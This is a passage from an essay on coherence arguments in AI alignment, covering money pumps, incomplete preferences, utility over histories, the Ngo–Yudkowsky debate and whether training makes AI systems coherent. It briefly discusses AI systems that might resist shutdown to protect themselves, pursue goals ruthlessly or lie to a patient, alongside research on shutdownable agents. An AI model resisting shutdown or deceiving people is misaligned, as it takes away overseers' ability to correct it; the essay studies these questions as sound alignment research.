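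Thornley wins the logical argument, since one possible agent is enough to refute a claim about all agents. Yudkowsky's question about powerful agents is harder to dismiss. One commenter pointed out that an agent with a single gap in its preferences is very nearly an expected utility maximizer. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. He also thought it could well be right that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, will probably get something close to an expected utility maximizer. His main point was that money pumps and theorems don't make it likely that a powerful agent with incomplete preferences will later fill in the gaps.

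The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had already published a stronger pump for completeness, in a 2022 book on money pumps. In Chang's pump the agent may make the losing swaps but doesn't have to. In Gustafsson's, its preferences compel it at every step. As Thornley reports the reasoning, it goes as follows:

1. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. It means that swapping the album for the egg with the charge isn't irrational, because the original egg is out of reach.
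2. Making both swaps is irrational, because the agent ends up with less than it could have had.
3. An irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap was irrational.
4. An agent must therefore keep the egg whenever the alternative is a later choice between the album and the egg with the charge. Gustafsson uses this requirement to construct the compulsory pump.

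Thornley rejects the first step, at least as a prediction about AI. If an agent follows his rule, its choices depend on options it has turned down and can no longer reach. Separability may be a sound principle of rationality, but people could still build an agent that violates it. The rule requires memory, and one commenter asked whether an agent could put that memory to better use. An agent that forgets the egg as soon as it gives it up is vulnerable to Chang's pump.

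Completeness also matters to the rest of the argument. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. He suspects that older and less careful pumps for those axioms also fail when preferences are incomplete.

### Planning ahead with incomplete preferences

As worded, Thornley's rule covers only what the agent has already turned down. Suppose an agent with the egg can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If it keeps the egg, it hasn't broken the rule, but it has missed a free dollar.

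Sami Petersen addresses this problem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. His agent chooses between whole plans. At each point it considers the plans that are acceptable from there, and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. In the example, keeping the egg is worse than the plan that ends with the egg plus a dollar, so the agent trades the egg for the album. It can then keep the album or trade it for the egg plus a dollar.

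Petersen proves that agents that follow this rule are opportunistic, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. The proofs cover agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that predict their own later choices. For the first kind, he has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Such an agent may end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it must refuse the egg with the charge, as if it preferred the album. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it is harmless if the agent knew its options from the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it sets off towards the hay, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

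An agent may also come across options it hadn't foreseen. Petersen shows that trammelling doesn't occur if these options lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about. If they lead to new outcomes, limited trammelling can occur. Suppose we can sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none in different classes. However many choices the agent makes, it will still choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. Petersen doesn't cover cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events.

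Wentworth replied that Petersen had defined the problem away. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI that lets people shut it down. For that purpose, Wentworth said he cares about what the agent does, not what it could have done. Whether such preferences help you predict the agent depends on when you make the forecast. Once the mule has set off for the hay, you can predict its route by treating it as if it preferred hay. Before that, it has no such preference, and a utility function that ranked hay above water would be wrong about half the time if the mule picks at random.

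### Contracts that fill the gaps

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth himself argued that a system with incomplete preferences can be impossible to exploit. His example was a market, which he thought you could treat as a committee of traders who each maximize their own utility. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, convinced him that he had overlooked contracts, and Wentworth and David Lorell set out the resulting argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

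John and David share a pizza. From time to time someone offers to swap it for another, and they accept only if both of them prefer the new one. These are the utilities that matter:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They would do better if they agreed to allow both switches.

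The terms have to be fair, because one kind of offer may be more common than the other. Suppose John's concession would turn 10 per cent of their final pizzas from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would turn 20 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni. David would lose too much. So they toss a coin when they sign the contract, and David makes his concession only if it lands heads. On average, the share of anchovy pizzas stays the same, mushroom falls by 10 percentage points, and pepperoni rises by 10. Each gains 0.1 units of utility.

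Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any system that prefers B to A but can't compare either of them with C. Such a system can fill in its missing preferences at random, with probabilities that leave C as likely as before but make B more likely and A less likely. They also show that if a system's preferences contain no such trio, some utility function fits them. So a system that can commit itself in advance, or modify itself, has a reason to fill in its missing preferences.

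The argument assumes that the system swaps only when it prefers what it gets. This rule handles incomplete preferences poorly, since it can stop an agent from accepting the album as a step toward the egg plus a dollar. Petersen says his own results rule out any commitment that would predictably make his agent better off by its own standards. The contract also fits a committee better than a single mind, because an agent that can't compare an egg with an album need not contain one part that wants the egg and another that wants the album.

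Wentworth and Lorell call their argument informal and list several problems with it. John and David ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign the contract. They also need to agree about which offers are likely. If they learn that many vegetarians want to exchange sausage pizza for mushroom, mushroom becomes more valuable to them, so the contract would have to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking. Even if these problems can be fixed, the argument only gives a system a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Someone would still have to show that the system can make binding commitments and will notice the gain.

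Incomplete preferences also raise a problem that doesn't involve a money pump. Suppose one gamble gives you the egg if a coin lands heads and the album if it lands tails, while another gives you the album plus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. The second gamble gives you the same chance of each prize, with a dollar added. But whichever way the coin lands, you don't prefer the second gamble's prize to the first's, because a dollar isn't enough to settle the choice between egg and album. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality nevertheless requires you to prefer the second gamble.

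Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, starts from the plausible principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one of the other's. He shows that if your preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom. Anyone who gives up completeness may therefore also have to give up either independence or the principle. But Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and take this as a reason to revise decision theory.

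### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

The argument requires a money pump for every axiom and a reason to expect AI systems to protect themselves against pumps. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) doubts that either requirement is met. He suspects that the pump for completeness works for his purpose, which is to model how an AI system behaves and not to establish how it really makes decisions, but he thinks there is no pump for continuity.

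An AI system that promotes human wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then pay a penny to avoid a chance of that outcome, whether the chance was 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or one in a trillion. This may be strange, but it isn't a sure loss, because the penny always buys a lower risk. The system is also hard to exploit. If a swindler promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether it could spend the money better elsewhere.

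Even where a money pump exists, protecting against it may not be worthwhile. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Bales infers that either such cycles do little harm in practice or the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

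A money pump only harms an agent if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. If an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only somebody with access to the mineral can exploit them. People can also exploit the system by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect it against any of these. Developers might do better to teach the system about finance than to make its preferences consistent.

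An AI system might not want to remove cycles from its successors' preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it designs a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which makes things worse by the original system's preferences.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will be immune to every pump, but they apply less well to waste. Nobody exploits Robert when he buys one liver instead of ten dialysis machines. He loses 29 lives in his ordinary work, the kind that developers would train an AI system to do well. Bales grants in a footnote that events can lead an agent into a bad sequence of choices without an exploiter, though he thinks this only justifies protection against sequences that are likely to arise naturally. He ends up claiming only that AI systems will tend to come closer to expected utility maximization than they otherwise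 would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This weaker claim fits both exploitation and waste.

Agents with circular preferences, inconsistent betting odds or inconsistent rates of exchange will lose, provided that the relevant trades come up and they care about what they lose. Agents with incomplete preferences need not lose if they can plan ahead and remember what they have turned down. In the first three cases, whether the agent loses also depends on how we describe what it wants. Thornley mentions an agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and we can expect it to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting what it wants.

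## Whether expected utility theory rules any behaviour out

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that you can defend any behaviour by saying that the agent cares about the sequence of events. If a utility function may rank whole histories of what an agent observes and does, then every possible behaviour fits some utility function. You then couldn't predict anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

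### A utility function for a twitching robot

A robot whose motors follow a random number generator would twitch for as long as it had power, yet Shah's method can describe it as an expected utility maximizer. The method lists what the robot would do after each possible history, then assigns one point at each moment when the robot does what is on the list and no points when it does anything else. No other behaviour can score higher than the robot's own.

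An author of an earlier paper on the same construction pointed out that the recipe needs a small repair. Suppose a robot switches itself off at noon. It gets a point for that and can never score again. If it stayed on, it would lose the noon point but could earn one at every later moment by going back to the list, so switching off would not be its best option. The repair is to give the robot no more points once it has departed from the list. Shah replied that he had assumed an agent that never stops, for which either version works.

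*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) mentions that other people had made this observation before Shah. One LessWrong user had called the result the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Some preferences over histories are ordinary, though. AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who flew out and back. She has paid twice to end up where she began, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip.

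Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't help rule out behaviour here, because most of their axioms concern lotteries. If an agent knows exactly what each action leads to, the axioms require only that it can rank the results without cycles. An observer who sees one history happen can always rank that history highest. Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to compress a description of an agent's choices into one number for each outcome, and the theorem doesn't limit what those numbers are.

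Shah was attacking the argument that a much more intelligent system will look to us like an expected utility maximizer, because we couldn't spot a mistake it had missed. The argument concludes that the system will be dangerous, because expected utility maximizers are dangerous. But the twitching robot is also an expected utility maximizer, and it isn't dangerous. One commenter objected that it might be, because a broken robot can't twitch, so it would have a reason to protect itself. That would be true if its utility function rewarded it for twitching as much as possible. But if Shah's robot breaks down at three o'clock, his recipe gives it a point for breaking down then. Both utility functions fit everything the robot did before three, and they give opposite predictions about whether it will try to prevent the breakdown.

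Shah thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but he bases this on what people want and how they build AI, not on a theorem. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the recipe works for every object in the universe. He argues that if modelling something as an expected utility maximizer is a *good idea*, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. He is probably right, but you can't learn from the theorem which systems it is a good idea to model that way.

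### What a fixed list of outcomes excludes

Wentworth and Lorell think the objection is based on a misunderstanding of coherence. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), they say the question is whether a system maximizes utility "over some specific stuff", rather than over anything at all. In their theorem, that stuff is the final state of the world. They agree that if you could also hand out rewards along the way, you could make any behaviour optimal.

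We can measure how much difference this makes by counting. Suppose an agent chooses once between each pair of five goods: an apple, a banana, a carrot, a date and a fig. There are ten pairs with two options each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choice. If the agent has a strict ranking of the five goods, the ranking determines all ten choices. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rankings, and each produces a different pattern. The other 904 patterns are impossible for such an agent because they all contain a circle.

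If the utility function ranks histories instead, all 1,024 patterns of the ten choices fit, because we can give whichever history happens a utility of 1 and the others 0. A much smaller change also makes every pattern fit. If an apple chosen over a banana counts as a different outcome from an apple chosen over a carrot, there are twenty outcomes instead of five, and we can rank the ten that the agent chose above the ten that it rejected.

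| Goods | Pairs | Possible patterns | Fit a strict ranking of the goods | Fit a utility over histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 35 trillion |

An agent that tossed a coin for each choice would look consistent about one time in nine with five goods, but only about one time in ten million with ten. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence that an agent has a ranking when there are five goods, but very strong evidence when there are ten.

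A ranking also lets us predict choices we haven't seen. If the agent chooses the apple over the banana, the banana over the carrot, the carrot over the date and the date over the fig, we can work out what it would choose from each of the other six pairs. But if the agent can have any utility function over histories, seeing nine of the ten choices doesn't help us predict the last.

The same thing happens with gambles. There are four possible pairs of answers to Allais's two questions. An expected utility maximizer with strict preferences can give only two of these pairs if the outcomes are sums of money, but can give any of the four if the outcomes also include regret.

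### Who decides what counts as an outcome

So the theory does rule behaviour out once somebody has fixed the outcomes. But an observer who fixes them after seeing the choices can reach whichever verdict she likes. She can make almost anyone look inconsistent by describing the outcomes coarsely enough, or make anyone look consistent by describing them finely enough, since no two offers are exactly alike. For example, she can count a banana offered on Monday and a banana offered on Tuesday as different outcomes. One remedy is to ask the person who chose whether the difference mattered to them, but this only works if they know the answer and tell the truth.

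In his own examples, Yudkowsky usually specifies which outcomes matter before he judges a choice. He stipulates that Robert, who runs the hospital, cares only about the number of lives he saves. He says that logic can't prove that all apples are equally good, and that you have to say which things you prefer before anyone can accuse you of wasting them. He even accepts that someone could make Allais's choices because she enjoys feeling certain. That isn't a mathematical error, but it means she cares more about how she feels for the minute she spends deciding than about the millions of dollars or the lives at stake.

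We can often make these assumptions about people because we know a lot about what they want. It is much less clear why we could make them about an AI system. When a commenter suggested considering only utility functions over states of the world, Shah replied that he first wanted to know why an AI system would have such preferences. If the answer was that people will want systems that pursue goals, he already agreed that people would get such systems, and the theorem had added nothing. He also thinks that snapshots of the world leave out too much. For example, two snapshots might show the same sum in someone's bank account, even though she earned it in one case and stole it in the other.

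Wentworth's original answer started from resources such as money and energy. These are useful for many purposes, so we can assume that a system would rather not waste them, and infer its other preferences from what it spends them on. If it spends resources to move from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same state with fewer resources whatever happened, it has wasted some. He thought the assumption about waste was reasonable for future AI because developers care about certain resources, can easily measure how much of them a system uses, and will train it not to waste them.

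This gives observers a way to choose the outcomes before they look at the behaviour. But it only works if they can recognize a resource. Wentworth asks what program could find all the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, and he doesn't have an answer. The assumption also depends on which resources are measured. If developers count the electricity a system uses but not the time its users spend checking its work, they have no reason to expect it to be economical with users' time.

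Wentworth now prefers a different reply, which he gave in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Technically you can model anything as a utility maximizer, but the utility functions that fit usually concern details very close to the system in space and time. The function that fits the twitching robot is about its own joints over the next second. It would be much more informative to find that a system's behaviour fits a function about something distant, such as how many trees are standing in another country in ten years. Since some utility function always fits, the question becomes what the fitting functions are about, which takes evidence to answer.

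Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes a related distinction. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly. Much of the discussion of his post concerns whether such an AI would be a "pure consequentialist", meaning that it cares only about what the world is like after it has acted. An AI system could also have preferences about other things, such as what it does along the way. For example, one system might want only that a patient recovers, while another also wants not to lie to her. Both can be coherent, but only the second has a reason to tell the truth when a lie would help the patient just as much.

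A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said a superintelligent AI would care only about future outcomes, and Byrnes added a caveat to the post. Another commenter thought it was too easy to say that other preferences are possible. They argued that you have to write down the whole utility function, including how the system trades honesty against recovery, and that it may be so complicated that training is unlikely to produce it. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't written one down. He said that a utility function can always include other preferences, and that this implies nothing about behaviour until you restrict what the function can be.

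In the discussion of Shah's argument, someone described a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market. None of them cares about making money, but they all want the prices to show funny numbers like 69 and 666. Anyone who wanted money could make easy profits, but nobody tries. Another commenter replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that the traders who took it would set the prices. That is correct if at least one pupil wants the money and pupils who go broke have to stop trading. If every pupil only wants funny numbers, the opportunities for easy profit remain.

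We could require the utility function to be simple instead of restricting what it is about. One LessWrong commenter suggested that capable agents tend to behave in ways that simple utility functions explain, and not just in ways that simple rules describe, but he wasn't sure what the argument for this was. Physical limits exclude most of the functions that Shah's recipe allows. To respond in an arbitrary way to every possible series of 100 yes-or-no observations, a system would need a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. But a limit on memory doesn't exclude the twitching robot, because it needs only a random number generator, not a table.

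### Ngo asks for a prediction

In a written conversation about AI in September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what a person's utility function ranks. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to convey this without exercises. He said Ngo might have to work out, a few dozen times, how to pump money from agents whose choices supposedly couldn't fit expected utility.

Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. Yudkowsky said his answer depended on whether you could see honour as helping to navigate a path through time to a destination. Ngo replied that people often don't think of their principles that way. For example, they have an instinct not to kill, even though evolution produced it. Yudkowsky said this only shows that people are bad at noticing the structure of their own minds. They had misunderstood each other, because Ngo thought the agent had to see the purpose of its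 honour, while Yudkowsky meant that an onlooker could see it.

If the outcomes are sums of money, the agent's refusal of money doesn't fit the theory. If an onlooker may redescribe the outcomes to explain any refusal, no refusal can count against the theory. But the theory can be tested if we specify beforehand that the agent cares about money and about how many lies it tells. Suppose it turns down £1,000 for telling a lie and later accepts £100 for telling one just like it. It could have told only the first lie and been £900 richer for the same number of lies. A theory that includes honour can therefore rule out some behaviour, as long as honour is included before the agent makes its choices.

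Ngo then asked for successful predictions that somebody had made using expected utility theory. Yudkowsky gave several examples:

- Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and the same brains got people to the Moon. Yudkowsky considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence than anything in economics.
- If somebody wants money and a regulation stops them from making it in one way, they will look for a way around the regulation.
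- If you train a large neural network until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to the possible ways that events could unfold. By default it will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

He admitted that this doesn't happen often, because people have already made shallower predictions that cover the theory's deep ones. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Without evolution there is no obvious reason why animals should want to reproduce rather than, say, roll down hills, but a sceptic will call the prediction common sense. He thinks we similarly overlook how much the theory explains when it predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen.

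Ngo still objected that people have often overestimated how well the data supports an elegant theory, and that the only reliable protection is to make predictions that could turn out false. He argued that biologists have used evolution to make many new predictions, so an equally deep theory of intelligent agents should yield some too. Yudkowsky replied that we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings, and must reason about them as well as we can even though we have already seen the results. Ngo thought this made it a bigger problem that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either one.

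Yudkowsky asked what new predictions anyone had ever made using the notion of probability. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he should then be able to credit expected utility theory with every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as the ones that decide when to stop searching and take the best option so far. He thought this would be too easy a way to win. Ngo agreed that these examples were better than nothing, but said they related to shallow properties of the theory.

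Yudkowsky's examples don't all support expected utility theory. The Moon landings show that human intelligence works far outside the conditions in which it evolved. They count against the idea that it is just a bundle of habits suited to the savanna, but they don't show whether the engineers' preferences satisfied the independence axiom. We can predict that people will look for loopholes in a regulation only because we assume that they want money, and the prediction doesn't require multiplying anything by a probability. If somebody obeyed the regulation and gave up, we could say that she cared about obeying the law. The prediction about neural networks is the best of the three because it would be wrong if a trained system followed fixed rules or combined values and probabilities in some other way. But Ngo had asked for predictions that had already succeeded, and in 2021 this one hadn't.

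Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the comments, saying that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same kind of thing. He argued that nobody asks for proof that calculus is powerful before using it on the planets, and that the sensible question is how we know the planets move in the way a particular piece of calculus describes. Ngo answered that an abstraction first has to be definite enough to make predictions. He said that expected utility is well defined in some very limited artificial settings, but that elsewhere it may only be a suggestive metaphor, like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows.

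Yudkowsky is right that mathematics doesn't need advance predictions; Wald's theorem is true whether or not anyone has used it to predict anything. But the claim that trained AI systems will come close to maximizing expected utility, over kinds of outcomes we can specify, is empirical, more like the theory of gravity than calculus. Ngo can therefore fairly ask for advance predictions to support it. He hasn't shown that the claim is false, only that many other theories could share its existing successes.

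### Testing the theory on bacteria

Wentworth answered Ngo's request with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often convert one substance it needs into another and back again. Suppose it can do this with substances A and B, and each conversion uses one unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Both conversions are useful, because sometimes A is plentiful and sometimes B is. But a bacterium that does both at once uses two units of ATP for nothing. Wentworth predicts that it will suppress one of the two conversions.

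He generalizes this to any number of reactions. At any given time, we should be able to assign a value to each substance, including ATP, so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If ATP has a value of 1, and A and B have values a and b, the cell will turn A into B only if b is at least a + 1, and B into A only if a is at least b + 1. These can't both be true, so no values fit a cell that runs both reactions.

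It is harder to spot the waste in a longer cycle, such as this one with a third substance, C:

| Reaction | The cell runs it only if |
|---|---|
| A + 1 ATP → B | b ≥ a + 1 |
| B → C + 1 ATP | c + 1 ≥ b |
| C + 2 ATP → A | a ≥ c + 2 |

If you add up the three conditions, a, b and c cancel and you get 1 ≥ 3, which is false. The full cycle uses three units of ATP and produces only one. But if the cell runs just the first two reactions, we can set a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The ingredients of the third reaction are then worth 2 and its product is worth nothing, so the cell should suppress it.

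This is a prediction because Wentworth defines the outcomes beforehand as amounts of chemicals, which rules out explaining a cycle by saying the bacterium values the cycle itself. He expects exceptions in cells' signalling networks, where cells burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to changes. Values placed only on amounts of chemicals leave out what a signal is worth as information.

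He also says that an exception elsewhere would probably lead us to something the cell is doing that we hadn't understood. One commenter objected that this sounds as if a false prediction wouldn't count against the theory. Wentworth replied that it would count very heavily against expected utility theory if researchers looked into the exception and found nothing new going on. Another commenter compared this with the Carnot limit. If somebody shows you a heat engine that seems to beat it, you look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics.

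Biochemists call these loops futile cycles and already know that some animals use them to generate heat. If we count heat as a product, and the heat from each conversion is worth at least as much as a unit of ATP, the values are consistent again. Weirich and Broome do the same thing when they add regret to Allais's outcomes. Here, researchers can test whether an animal needs the heat by blocking the cycle and seeing if it gets dangerously cold. But Wentworth's reply only works if researchers decide in advance what would count as a useful function. Every cycle that burns energy gives off some heat, so researchers who accept any effect as a function will always find one.

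Even if bacteria passed this test, the result would do little to distinguish expected utility theory from the simpler idea that natural selection removes waste. Wentworth admits that the prediction is trivial to anyone who understands the theory well, and that it involves only utility, not *expected* utility. To test expected utility, he needs an organism that stores something, such as fat, for an uncertain future. The value the organism now puts on its fat should be an average of what fat would be worth in each environment it might meet, weighted by something like the chance of meeting that environment, and the weights should be consistent.

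Suppose fat is worth 10 in a famine and 1 in times of plenty, while some other reserve is worth 2 in a famine and 6 in times of plenty. If an organism values fat at 3.7, it is giving famine a weight of 0.3, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. It should then value the other reserve at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8. If it values that reserve at 3.6 instead, it is giving famine a weight of 0.6, and no single weight fits both values. An observer couldn't detect this inconsistency from the value of fat alone, because some weight fits any value between 1 and 10.

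Ngo called the bacteria example very useful and thought collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to settle the disagreement. Wentworth hadn't seen any relevant results when he made the predictions, and nobody in the discussion reported any. There seems to be no published test of either prediction. The one about stored reserves is more worth testing, because you might guess from common sense that a cell won't waste energy, but not that it will give famine the same weight in two different reserves.

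## What could make a trained AI system coherent

Bacteria that burned energy in pointless cycles left fewer descendants, so natural selection tended to remove that waste. An AI system has no such history, so a theorem about coherent agents applies to it only if something else removes its inconsistencies. Training might remove them, or the system might remove them itself. A system might also become coherent as it becomes good at many different tasks.

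### Selection by training and markets

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. The algorithm has no access to the system's preferences, so it works against an inconsistency in them only if the inconsistency lowers the reward.

Suppose a developer trains a system to plan delivery routes, and the score counts parcels, fuel and drivers' time. In the mornings the system burns four litres of fuel to save an hour, but in the afternoons it won't burn two litres to save an hour. By taking an hour longer in the morning and an hour less in the afternoon, it could deliver the same parcels in the same total time with two litres less fuel. Robert made the same mistake with livers and dialysis machines. Training will tend to correct it because the score counts fuel, but wouldn't if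 the developer left fuel out.

How often the mistake comes up also matters. If circular preferences lower a system's score by three points once in every 10,000 tasks, removing them would raise its average score by 0.0003 points, which random variation in training could easily outweigh. Some scoring methods even reward circular swaps. If people rate each swap separately and approve of all three, the system gets three good ratings even though it ends up where it started.

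Even waste that lowers the score can persist in unfamiliar situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins in grids of up to 25 squares. In grids they hadn't seen, the agents with an ordinary reward collected only about two thirds of the value they could have collected in the time they took. Some of this shortfall is lack of skill, but it is also waste by the only standard the agents were supposed to meet.

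Researchers disagree about how much training determines in situations it didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar, two AI safety researchers, assume in a theorem about shutdown that training determines nothing in those situations, so an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He argues that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, because it has learned what theft is. He is right about theft, but the example doesn't show that consistency carries over to new situations. The route planner might have learned a single price for an hour, which it would also use at night, or one habit for mornings and another for afternoons.

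Markets select among finished products. Customers will abandon a system if they notice that it is wasteful, but they may keep an inconsistent one if it does more for them than its rivals.

### Agents that notice their losses

A system might also remove its own inconsistencies. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace argues that if an agent's inconsistencies make it lose things it wants, it has an incentive to remove them, which she calls a coherence pressure. For the incentive to have an effect, the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences that it can't easily inspect. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth its attention. The agent must also see the prospect of loss as a reason to change its preferences, and be able to change them.

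Grace doubts whether the last condition holds. Someone who pays three pennies to get her own apple back has also made three trades that she considered improvements. It isn't obvious why she should conclude that the trades were a mistake because they lost her three pennies, rather than that the improvements were worth three pennies.

Grace also illustrates the problem with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1 without minding either trade, so by its own standards $2 is worth no more than $1. If it thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then a loaf is worth one apple and also two. The inconsistency spreads from one good to the next, until the agent can justify almost any price for almost anything. It can then argue equally well that more consistent preferences would make it better off and that less consistent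 ones would.

She isn't sure that the inconsistency always spreads this far. People with slightly inconsistent preferences don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and she has the impression that they become more consistent over time. But she wants an explanation of what makes them more consistent before applying the argument to AI.

People may be able to correct themselves partly because they don't treat all their preferences as equally important. Robert wants the liver only because it saves a life, so when he sees that the money would have saved more lives elsewhere, he knows which preference to give up. If he were as attached to buying livers as to saving lives, the comparison would give him no reason to give up one preference rather than the other. So an agent can correct itself most easily when it already has a goal that overrides its other preferences. To predict the result,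 you would have to know what that goal is, and coherence doesn't determine it.

Grace expects an agent that becomes coherent to resemble its earlier self. If it used to waver over buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to value the exact series of purchases it was going to make anyway. It will also get more of what it wants, just as a company gets more done if it doesn't keep changing its chief executive and reversing its plans. She therefore thinks that agents tend to pursue goals more effectively as they become more coherent, and that they are unlikely to end up like Shah's twitching robot.

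According to AI Impacts, the pressure toward coherence may still be so weak that it often makes no difference. Developers could detect and fix a system's inconsistencies themselves, but they want the system to share their preferences. Grace points out that it is less clear whether they would have any other reason to care about its coherence.

### The demand for generality

The third argument starts from competence. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned how the environment works. They measure success by regret, the difference between the expected utility the agent gets and the most it could have got. The theorem makes these assumptions:

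- The agent makes a single decision, which doesn't influence anything else that its utility depends on. Classifying a photograph qualifies, but steering a robot doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's regret stays below a fixed bound after every local intervention and every random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant.
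- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function.

In almost all such cases, the observer can recover a causal model from the agent's decisions. The model covers everything that affects the agent's utility, and specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. It is exact if the agent's regret is zero. If the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are at most proportional to the regret, and the observer may miss some weak causal links.

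The proof relies on finding the changes at which the agent's best decision switches. The walker from the first example takes her umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above one half. Suppose we tell her that, with probability q, somebody will stop the rain. If she starts leaving the umbrella at home once q passes 1/6, then 5/6 of her original estimate must equal 1/2, so we can infer from her decisions alone that she originally put the chance of rain at 0.6.

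But we needed her utilities to work out the original chance of rain. If we had thought they were 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, we would have expected her to switch when the chance of rain was 2/3, and concluded that the original chance was 0.8.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without experimenting, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent can acquire this knowledge. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, the agent can't learn which is right, so it can't make good decisions under all the changes.

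*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Its goal may be to reach certain states in a certain order, for example, or to complete either of two such tasks. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

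The observer can then work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

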